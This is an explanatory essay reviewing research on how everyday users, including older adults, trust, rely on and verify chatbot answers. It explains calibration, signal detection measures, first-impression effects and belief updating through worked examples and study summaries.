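# How non-experts and older adults come to trust, doubt and check chatbot answers

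## Trust, reliance and calibration: what the words mean and how they are measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. Non-specialists now ask them about symptoms, pensions, tenancy agreements and recipes. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones are often just as fluent, and the person asking may know too little about the subject to spot them. So an everyday user (someone using a chatbot for their own purposes, without specialist knowledge of AI or of the question) has to rely on something other than subject knowledge to decide whether an answer is good enough.

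Researchers study that decision with experiments, surveys and logs of real conversations. Some of the work concerns older adults, whose minimum age may be 50, 60 or 65 depending on the study. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay for the MIT AgeLab, Yarza Navarro-Schär points out that older people tend to need more health information and that difficulty getting care pushes them towards chatbots. Yarza Navarro-Schär adds that it is still an open question how excessive and insufficient trust vary with age.

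Much of the confusion in this literature comes from how words are used. "Trust" can mean a questionnaire score, a habit of accepting answers, or a failure to check them, and a person can easily show one without the others.

### Terms from the age of autopilots

Most of the vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and dates from when those machines were autopilots or factory controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is choosing to switch the machine on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it properly or lets it bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting it, and they attributed much of this to false alarms, which teach people to ignore the alarm. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without thinking about what remains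 for the human to do. Two narrower terms are complacency, which is checking a system less when it has usually been right, and algorithm aversion, which is abandoning an automated adviser after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the alternative.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. They argue that trust should match what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

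They also described trust as one step in a sequence. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust then shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. They therefore wrote, in a sentence that is often quoted, that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

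### Trusting, relying and checking

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it, whatever the user says about trust. Suppose a man who thinks chatbots make things up has ten minutes to send a complaint to his energy supplier. He asks a chatbot what notice the supplier owes him and pastes in the reply, relying completely on a source he distrusts. His neighbour trusts chatbots, but she asks the pharmacist about her blood-pressure tablets and follows the pharmacist's advice, so she has not relied on a chatbot for that question.

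Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found much the same in interviews with eight graduate students. The students thought poorly of AI but used it constantly because it was private and always available. They avoided their teaching assistants, whom they thought highly of, for fear of looking foolish. "I use it way more than I probably should," one said of AI. The sample was very small, and the students were describing their own reliance. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, observed reliance directly. They gave 15 participants computer-security tasks and a chatbot that they had secretly trained to give bad advice on some of them. Some participants rated their trust very low and still completed the task as the chatbot advised. They had no internet access, so following the chatbot was also the easiest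 way to finish.

Verification is any step a user takes to test an answer against something other than the answer itself, such as opening a cited page, phoning the council or measuring a shelf. Rereading the answer to see if it sounds sensible does not count. Checking an answer does not imply distrust of the chatbot, just as counting your change does not imply distrust of the shop. Verification also does not guarantee a good decision, because a user can check against a bad website and end up worse informed than before.

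Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses both terms this way for chatbots. Both depend on whether the answer was correct, which the user does not know at the time, so they are a poor guide to how careful the user was. Someone who checks a wrong answer twice and still accepts it has overrelied, while someone who accepts a right answer without reading it properly has not, though that habit will eventually lead them to accept a wrong one.

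Overreliance and underreliance are also easy to confuse with too much or too little trust. Yarza Navarro-Schär describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over several weeks of advice from the chatbot. By his account, ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and reinforced his decision to stay at home, until he entered intensive care with a pulmonary embolism in July 2025. The essay presents this as overtrust. If the allegations are true, it is certainly overreliance, because he acted on wrong answers. But we can't tell from his conduct alone whether he trusted ChatGPT a great deal or mainly wanted to avoid hospital and welcomed the support.

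### One hundred answers, three users

Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts or relies on a chatbot overall and how often it is right. Discrimination is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, case by case. A user can be well calibrated with no discrimination at all.

Suppose a chatbot gives three people the same 100 answers, 90 of which are right, and none of them knew any of the answers beforehand. User A accepts all 100. User B accepts 90 picked at random. User C also accepts 90, but has some way of telling right answers from wrong ones.

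| User | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Total accepted | Mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 81 | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| C | 88 | 2 | 90 | 4 |

B and C both accept answers exactly as often as the chatbot is right, so their overall reliance is perfectly calibrated. But B makes 18 mistakes, accepting nine wrong answers and rejecting nine right ones, while C makes four, because only C discriminates between right and wrong answers. A also does better than B, because a person who can't tell the answers apart makes fewer mistakes by accepting everything from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time than by accepting only 90% of its answers. However, A does better only if all mistakes are equally harmful, and taking a wrong dose may do far more harm than ignoring a right one.

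B's pattern is called probability matching. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that some studies of automated aids have found it, though more often people underestimate the aid and use it less than its accuracy warrants. The example also shows that a published error rate of one in ten can help a person become calibrated but doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

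### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, can quantify the difference between B and C. In this model, each answer gives the user a stronger or weaker impression that it is sound. Right answers give a stronger impression on average than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions. The criterion is how strong the impression must be for the user to accept an answer. It is low for lenient users, who accept nearly everything, and high for suspicious ones.

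The formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A half becomes 0, nine tenths becomes 1.28 and one fifth becomes −0.84. User B accepts nine tenths of the right answers and nine tenths of the wrong ones, so d′ is 1.28 − 1.28, or zero. User C accepts 88 of 90 right answers (2.01) and 2 of 10 wrong ones (−0.84), which gives a d′ of 2.85. The criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed: −1.28 for B and −0.58 for C. Negative values mean a readiness to accept.

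Suppose C grows more suspicious, with no change in skill, and c rises to 0.5. C would now accept almost none of the wrong answers, so the overreliance would nearly disappear. But C would also accept only about 74 of the 90 right answers, 14 fewer than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise treats overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

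User A's d′ can't be calculated directly, because A accepts every answer, right or wrong, and z of 1 is infinite. The same paper recommends a common repair, which is to add 0.5 to each count of accepted answers and 1 to each total. This gives A a d′ of about 0.85, even though A did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With 90 right answers and only 10 wrong ones, the repair lowers the two proportions by different amounts. A d′ based on only a few wrong answers is therefore somewhat suspect, and the paper advises estimating it over several tasks.

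*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements about such things as skin lesions, deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's own first judgement, people accepted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Put into the formula, those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of about 0.6, which means they leaned towards rejecting both.

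The AI systems were mostly for prediction and classification, some of the participants were doctors, and everyone had a judgement of their own. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax form has no such judgement, so I would not expect the tendency to reject advice to carry over reliably. The two problems also call for different remedies. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, which is close to chance, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice, even with no gain in skill. On a set of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and their criterion was already close to neutral, so they needed to get better at telling when the AI was wrong.

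### What each measure leaves out

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. The experiments did not share a standard measure. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. Measuring underreliance matters because a warning that frightened people into rejecting every answer would appear successful in a study that counted only the wrong answers they accepted.

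| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust questionnaire | A stated attitude | Whether the person acts on it, and on which answers |
| Agreement rate | How often users go along with the AI | Whether they were right to (users B and C score the same) |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Overreliance | The right answers the same people rejected |
| Final accuracy | How many decisions came out right | Whether the credit belongs to the user or the AI |
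| Willingness to pay | The price a user puts on the AI's help | Trust as distinct from need, budget and doubt about one's own knowledge |
| Logged checking | Pages a user opened | What the user made of them, and any check made off screen |
| d′ and criterion | Skill and leniency, separately | Cases where nobody knows the right answer, or wrong answers are too few |

Agreement is also a flawed measure because people can agree with a chatbot without relying on it. Someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for example, will agree with a chatbot that gives the same answer. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished. This lets researchers count how often people gave up a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. The design is less realistic,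 though, because people often turn to a chatbot when they have no answer, and having to write one down first may make them think harder than they would at home.

In real conversations, users also do more than accept or reject an answer. They rephrase the question, keep half the answer and ask for the rest again. Chat logs record all of this, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users say next and reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions. Because self-reports of checking are noisy, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to collect logs of web browsing. These come closer to measuring behaviour, but they miss offline checks, such as a phone call to a daughter.

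### Why a trust score cannot stand in for behaviour

Trust questionnaires have some validity. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes tests of a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. However, intention is the step before behaviour in Lee and See's chain, and the link between the two is weak.

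Patton gathered published correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated aid and how much they depended on it. The weighted average was 0.15, so stated trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a sample of six people. Trust was a somewhat better predictor of how closely people watched the automation (−0.31, so the more trusting watched less), but very few studies measured this. The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), added that making an aid more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A survey could therefore show a large rise in trust when behaviour had changed much less.

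People's dependence on a system can also change without a matching difference in how much they say they trust it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence followed the aid's accuracy, but their trust ratings did not differ between the two groups.

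Most of this evidence predates chatbots or concerns other machines. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people answered comprehension questions with a conversational bot. Their stated trust and their behaviour differed so much that the experimenters coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them under 25, and found no detectable link between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (a correlation of 0.01). The survey measured each with a single question, which makes any real link harder to detect, and it could have missed a modest one. Both measures were also self-reported, so the survey cannot show how often people actually checked.

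The best evidence that trust does predict reliance comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Participants worked through 30 problems with an AI assistant, learned the correct answer after each one, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they went on to accept 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These results may differ from Patton's partly because participants rated their trust just before the next decision, having just seen how the AI performed, whereas Patton's correlations compare different people, one of whom may mean by "seven" what another means by "five". Unlike these participants, everyday users seldom learn the correct answer afterwards.

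Among the doctors, however, more trust went with accepting more wrong diagnoses, and less trust with rejecting more right ones. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, reports a similar pattern: trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance, and the more trusting doctors were better at taking up right advice and worse at resisting wrong advice. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in the criterion. It suggests that even a perfect measure of someone's trust would reveal mainly how readily they accept answers, and very little about whether they can pick out the wrong ones.

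## First impressions of accuracy

Trust may mostly reflect how readily someone accepts answers. A common assumption is that a chatbot's first few answers set that readiness, so that users keep trusting a chatbot that starts well and never regain trust in one that starts badly. Some evidence supports this, but most of it comes from tools much simpler than a chatbot, and people use "first impression" to mean three different things.

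A "first impression of accuracy" can mean the belief a person holds before asking a chatbot anything, the accuracy of the first answers they see, or a lasting effect of the order in which they see right and wrong answers. Someone whose first five answers include four wrong ones has good reason to trust the chatbot less. To isolate the effect of order, suppose Ann and Bill each ask 20 questions and get four wrong answers, but Ann's come at the start and Bill's at the end. If Ann still relies on the chatbot less than Bill does after all 20, her early answers have had more influence than her later ones. Psychologists call this a primacy effect. When the latest answers count most, they call it a recency effect.

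The timing of the comparison matters. After ten questions, Ann has seen six right answers and Bill has seen ten, so a sensible person in Ann's place would trust the chatbot less. A difference in trust shows an effect of order only if it remains after all 20 questions. This weakens some of the published evidence.

### Before the first answer

Most people now come to a chatbot with expectations, which can come from using it for something different. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the outputs to control how often the system was right at each task. Participants carried over part of their estimate of its accuracy from one task to the next, although a rational user would have started each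 task afresh, since skill at grammar is little evidence of skill at planning a trip. For every 10 points higher they rated the system's accuracy at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. People who were generally inclined to trust automation and people who knew more about AI also started with higher estimates.

Someone's first impression of a chatbot's tax advice may come from the letter it helped them write last week. These first impressions also change slowly. As results came in, participants moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted.

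### One, three or five errors in ten

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accuracy of an AI tool's first outputs affects people's reliance on it. They showed 577 US adults ten demonstrations of a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each demonstration included a sketch, the instruction a hypothetical user had typed, and the resulting diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the ten diagrams were wrong, and the errors fell on either the simplest or the most complicated ones. Participants guessed each time whether the tool would succeed, earning ten cents for a right guess, and afterwards saw a summary of how often it had failed.

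Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned $0.50. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the tool is worth to you. The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

Both drops in the average bid are statistically significant but small. The average bid was only six cents, or 22%, lower after five errors than after one. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate shown in the demonstrations, a chance to use it would have been worth about 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five, a fall of 44%. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have bid less than these amounts because they doubted their own ability. But such doubts should reduce all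 three values by the same proportion, so they don't explain why the bids were so close together. I think it's more likely that participants combined the ten demonstrations with what they already believed about AI tools.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected failing on an easy diagram to look worse than failing on a hard one. The bids were $0.23 after an easy failure and $0.25 after a hard one, and the difference was not significant.

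It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. A missing arrow in a diagram is easy to see, but a wrong pension age looks as plausible as the right one. People also seldom pay for each question. Even the group that had watched the tool fail half the time bid 21 cents, so they would presumably have kept using it if it were free. The groups also saw different numbers of errors, so the differences in their bids don't show whether the order of the errors mattered.

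### The same errors, early or late

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the order in which people see a system's right and wrong answers affects their trust in it. Participants reviewed a program that supposedly named insects and other arthropods from photographs. An entomologist on the team had actually written the labels and highlighted the part of each picture that she would use to identify the animal. Of the 40 labels, 19 (47.5%) were right. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

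The analysis covered 111 people. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest were students, mostly in computing, who knew little about insects. Everyone rated their trust in the program from 1 to 7 after every five pictures, and at the end they estimated its accuracy and filled in a trust questionnaire.

The order of correct and incorrect labels made no detectable difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the program and overestimated how often it was right. Among trained participants, those who saw the errors first reported much lower trust on average than any other group. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, and 21 of those 28 people said so in their comments. Although the last 19 labels in the errors-first group were all correct, only 8 of its 27 members said their trust had risen,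 and 11 said they did not trust the program. One participant noticed the improvement but by then found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

The novices probably reacted differently because they could not see the errors. Someone who knows nothing about butterflies can't tell a wrong name from a right one, so the two orders would have seemed nearly the same to them. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices might react as the trained group did if they could spot mistakes. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness is in the novices' position, but the same person may immediately spot a mistake about their own town or former job.

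The lower average trust in the errors-first group is weaker evidence of a lasting order effect than it seems, because the averages would differ even without one. A participant's trust might simply equal the share of labels that had been right so far. With the right labels first, it would then stay at 100% for the first three ratings and fall to 47.5% by the eighth, averaging about 80%. With the errors first, it would stay at zero for the first four ratings and end at the same 47.5%, averaging about 17%.

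The measures taken at the end are a fairer test, but their results are mixed. Trained participants who had seen the right labels first gave significantly higher estimates of the program's accuracy, even though both groups had by then seen the same 40 pictures. This looks like a real primacy effect, and it is more striking because anyone who thought the program was improving should have given the later labels more weight. On the closing trust questionnaire, however, the effect of order narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The experiment did not measure reliance, because participants had no decision to make with the program's help.

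A follow-up, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), did look at performance. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), it found that people who saw a system's strengths early went along with it more and made more mistakes. People who saw its weaknesses early made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, but they also underestimated the system. In signal detection terms, this sounds more like a change in the criterion than an improvement in telling right outputs from wrong ones.

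*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether practice could teach people when to rely on AI advice. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a text classifier. Before the main task, some of them practised on eight reviews and learned after each one whether the advice had been right. The practice reviews were arranged to make the classifier look good at first and worse later, or the reverse, or were shown in random order. The practice mainly made people rely on the advice less. The researchers think early exposure to the classifier's weaknesses may explain this. But half of the practice advice was wrong, which could have reduced people's reliance on it whatever the order.

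### Repairing a bad start

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people over three sessions, two days apart. Participants did two house searches per session. They had to find the one house out of 12 that met all of a fictional tenant's requirements, for a bonus of £0.25. They could look through the listings themselves or click a button for an automated adviser's suggestion, which they could check by opening the listing. Within a session, the adviser was either always right or always wrong. Each of the eight possible sequences went to a group of 24 to 26 people. Here, 011 means a wrong session followed by two right ones.

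Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after each session. The group with three good sessions (111) reported higher average trust than any group with two. Among the groups with two good sessions (110, 101 and 011), the timing of the bad one made no significant difference. Among the groups with only one, trust was higher when the good session came first (100) than when it came last (001). The 100 group reported about as much trust as the 011 group, which had received twice as much good advice.

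Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter and that a missed first chance makes later recovery "futile". Their results don't support the second claim, because trust in the 011 group rose after the second session and again after the third. The comparison between the 100 and 001 groups also has the same flaw as the average trust ratings for the insect program, because a fair tally would give success rates of 100%, 50% and then 33% in the first group, and 0%, 0% and then 33% in the second.

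A better comparison is between the 101 and 011 groups in the last session. By then, both had had one good and one bad session, and both were getting good advice. On the first search, 10 of the 24 people in the 101 group submitted the adviser's house, compared with 9 of the 26 in the 011 group. On the second search, 13 people in each group did. These counts, calculated from the published proportions, are small, but they show little sign that a bad start was still making people less willing to take the advice. Even in the 001 group, which had two bad sessions first, 10 of 24 people took the adviser's correct suggestion on the first search and 11 did on the second.

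Suggestions were easy to check in this experiment, which probably made trust easier to repair. Anyone could open the suggested listing and compare the rent with the budget, so they didn't need to trust the adviser to benefit from it. Across all groups, people who asked for a suggestion submitted it 62% of the time when it was right and 15% when it was wrong. Most chatbot answers are harder to check. The participants were also young, averaging 27.5 years old, with nobody over 62.

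### A larger test, and two with chatbots

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, doubted the earlier findings, partly because participants in the 2021 follow-up had chosen which items to inspect. They ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box that a fictitious AI had supposedly drawn around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

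In the first experiment, 60% of the AI's boxes were correct for every participant. Accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for a third. At the end, the three groups rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically (3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7). Their behaviour differed clearly only when the AI misplaced its box on a harder photograph. In those cases, the boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. These averages cover the whole session, so the difference may not have lasted.

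In the second experiment, people had a first session with an AI that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate and were told that it was being updated. In a second session, which was identical for everyone, agreement with the AI was 63%, 62% and 61%, respectively. A poor first session had no visible effect on later agreement, though the supposed update may have encouraged people to start afresh.

The evidence on order is thinner for chatbots that run on language models. Lit and colleagues gave 15 people a chatbot trained to give some bad security advice and saw no apparent link between trust and the order of the tasks. In their pilot, however, wrong directions through the Windows menus lowered people's trust in general. One participant in the main study opened the wrong application, could not make correct directions work there, and lost all trust in the chatbot. Although this was the participant's own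 mistake, it was visible, whereas bad advice about firewall settings is often hard to notice.

Yazan and colleagues had a larger sample, 199 people aged 19 to 78. Their chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave each participant three right and three wrong answers in random order. Whether the first answer was right did not significantly predict how often people agreed with the chatbot (p = 0.311) or whether they checked other websites (p = 0.080). Estimated agreement was lower after a right first answer. But from the published figures, a right first answer could have raised the odds of agreement by about 30% or cut them by more than half, so the experiment rules out only a large increase. It also tested a single first answer, whereas the insect study had an unbroken run of about 20.

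### Why the findings differ

The studies that found an effect of order used simulated classifiers and a scripted adviser, while the two chatbot studies found none. But the studies differ in more than the technology, so these results don't establish that first impressions no longer affect people.

| Study | System | Who could tell it was wrong | Effect of order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nourani and colleagues | Simulated insect classifier | People with training in entomology | On trained people's final accuracy estimates, but not significantly on closing trust |
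| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Scripted house-search adviser | Anyone who opened the listing | On average trust in some groups, with little sign of it in last-session behaviour |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Fictitious face finder | Anyone who could make out the face | Small, on hard images only |
| Lit and colleagues | Chatbot (language model) | People whose instructions visibly failed | None apparent among 15 people |
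| Yazan and colleagues | Chatbot (language model) | People who checked and found the right answer | None detected from the first answer |

An error can only damage a first impression if the user notices it, either because they know the subject or because someone tells them. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated question-answering system was right, and learned the truth after every bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers beforehand. Five confidently wrong answers in a row, on questions 11 to 15, lowered the average bet from about seven cents to five, and it had barely recovered by question 60. No group saw the same errors late, so the study can't show whether early errors do more damage, but it does show that people who know nothing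 about a subject can react strongly to early errors if they get feedback. Yazan and colleagues' participants got no feedback, so a wrong first answer may have gone unnoticed and left no bad impression.

The number of errors and how close together they come probably matter too. Nourani and colleagues showed participants 21 errors in a row. This is far worse than anything in the face experiments, where four in ten boxes were right even in the bad half. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, one confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on later bets, but three did. An everyday user whose chatbot is right nine times out of ten will rarely see a long run of errors at the start.

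People's existing beliefs also matter. About half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used chatbots every day, and one more answer adds little to hundreds of earlier ones. Anthis and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in reactions to errors on easy diagrams. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did value the tool less after these errors. After five of them, they bid about nine cents less than people who followed the subject more closely. This was an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, first answers may matter most to people who are new to chatbots, whom a sample of regular users leaves out.

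A bad first impression can also last because the user quits. Someone who closes the chatbot after two bad answers never sees the later good ones that might have changed their mind. These experiments mostly could not capture this because they paid people to stay, which doesn't happen at home. Even so, in Tolmeijer and colleagues' group with three bad sessions, the share who asked for the adviser's help fell from 54% on the first search to 29% on the last. Of all participants, 17% did not return for the second session, for whatever reason, despite a £1 bonus for doing so.

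## How trust changes with repeated use

Someone who asks a chatbot three questions a day will get about a thousand answers in a year. That much experience could correct a mistaken first impression and bring the user's trust close to the chatbot's real accuracy, but this depends on how much the user learns from each answer and whether they find out which answers were wrong.

### What ideal learning would look like

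Biswas and colleagues, whose participants used one AI system for grammar, travel plans and picture questions, compared them with a standard rule from probability theory. The rule treats a person's starting belief as a stock of imagined past cases and adds real cases as they come in:

expected accuracy = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the starting belief about how often the system is right, and S is the weight of that belief, measured in past cases. So far, the person has seen c right answers and f wrong ones.

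Suppose Carol expects a chatbot to be right 70% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. After ten right answers in a row, she should expect an accuracy of 17/20, or 85%. If the next answer is wrong, her estimate should fall to 17/21, or 81%. Dan also starts at 70%, but his belief has the weight of only two cases. Ten right answers raise his estimate to 11.4/12, or 95%, and one wrong answer then lowers it to 11.4/13, or 88%. Both are reasoning correctly, but the wrong answer lowers Dan's estimate by seven points and Carol's by only four because his initial belief had less weight.

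The formula uses only the totals, so the order of the answers makes no difference. Ann and Bill, who got the same four wrong answers at opposite ends of their 20 questions, should finish with the same estimate if they started with the same belief. Each new answer also matters less as answers accumulate. An eleventh right answer would have raised Carol's estimate only from 85% to just under 86%.

The rule assumes that the system's accuracy stays the same, which is rarely true of a chatbot at home. Providers replace the underlying model, and a good record on recipes is little evidence of accuracy on pensions. An ideal user would therefore keep a separate tally for each subject and give older cases less weight. Even then, the tally would improve only calibration, not discrimination.

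### Learning when someone supplies the right answer

The experiment made learning how accurate the AI was much easier than it is at home. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions, and each participant got ten questions of each type. For each question, they chose whether to use the AI or answer themselves. They then saw the correct answer and said how likely the AI was to be right next time. This produced 7,200 trials.

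To estimate S, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong. Someone at 70% who would rise to 73% or fall to 64% is treating that belief as worth ten cases, while someone who would rise to 80% or fall to 47% is treating it as worth two.

The researchers found the half-sized steps mentioned earlier by comparing people's estimates with this rule. For example, if Carol's first answer had been wrong, her estimate should have dropped from 70% to 64%, but a half-step would have left it at 67%. Some participants gave incoherent replies to the questions about S, so the researchers assumed a value of S for those participants. They tried 5, 10 and 20, and the average step stayed close to half each time.

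These beliefs did affect behaviour. A person's odds of using the AI on the next question were about 21% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher. Both figures follow from the published model that includes both beliefs. As with the doctors who rated their trust just before each diagnosis, a belief measured right before a decision helps predict that decision.

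### A half-step on average, but mostly no step at all

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data and found that people's reported beliefs did not change at all after 67.3% of trials. When beliefs did change, they moved about 95% as far as the rule implied. Few individual responses were the small, cautious adjustments that the average half-step suggests.

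People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was far from what they had expected. The rule's biggest steps also come after surprises, which probably explains why the average change was half a step even though only a third of the reports changed. Changes were also slightly more common at the start of a task, on about 37% of the first three trials and around 30% afterwards. This fits the rule, which gives early cases more weight.

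The 95% figure covers only the reports that moved, and Biswas and colleagues treat it as a description of those reports, not as a measure of how well people learn. They also caution that the two in three results that left a report unchanged may still have changed the person's belief. A person may round to the nearest ten, get tired of the slider or see no point in changing 85 to 86. Under the formula, a result often warrants only a change that small.

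Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the people who never moved the slider in any of their 30 trials. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. Everyone else started about as far off but ended 21 points away, after seeing equally surprising results. Someone who expects 70% accuracy on grammar and then sees three right answers in ten should come down to 50% (with S = 10), which is too big a change for rounding to hide. But the people who never moved the slider may have changed their minds and not bothered to report it, so the data can't be used to distinguish inattention from stubbornness.

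Even the people who adjusted were still off by 21 points after ten rounds of immediate, reliable feedback, which everyday users almost never get.

### When errors go unnoticed

People can find out whether some chatbot answers are right by acting on them. A bad recipe produces a bad meal, and wrong directions through a phone's settings lead to a menu that isn't there. But a person who reads that a tax deadline is in January, files in December and hears nothing more still doesn't know whether January was right. The same is true of most answers about history, side effects or how pensions work.

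The formula uses counts of successes and failures, but users can only count the failures they notice. If an answer seems fine and nothing goes wrong, they will probably count it as a success. Suppose Carol notices one error in five and otherwise follows the rule perfectly, starting again from p = 0.7 and S = 10. The table gives her average estimate for two chatbots, one right 90% of the time and the other 70%.

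| Answers so far | 90% accurate, all errors noticed | 90% accurate, one in five noticed | 70% accurate, all errors noticed | 70% accurate, one in five noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | 84% | 70% | 82% |
| 100 | 88% | 95% | 70% | 92% |
| 500 | 90% | 97% | 70% | 94% |

Carol's estimate for the better chatbot reaches the correct figure of 90% after about 25 answers and then keeps rising. Her estimate for the worse one was exactly right before she began, and experience made it less accurate. After 500 answers, her estimates for the two differ by only three or four points, although one makes three times as many errors as the other. She has done nothing irrational, but more practice of the same kind would make her more confident in the wrong estimates.

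The result depends on her counting unchallenged answers as successes, which not everyone will do. A more careful user might count only the answers they have checked. But people tend to check the answers that look odd, so this tally would contain too many errors and make the chatbot seem worse than it is. Other users may judge an answer by whether it agrees with what they already think. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback judged a model this way. An error that matches a popular misconception would then count in the chatbot's favour.

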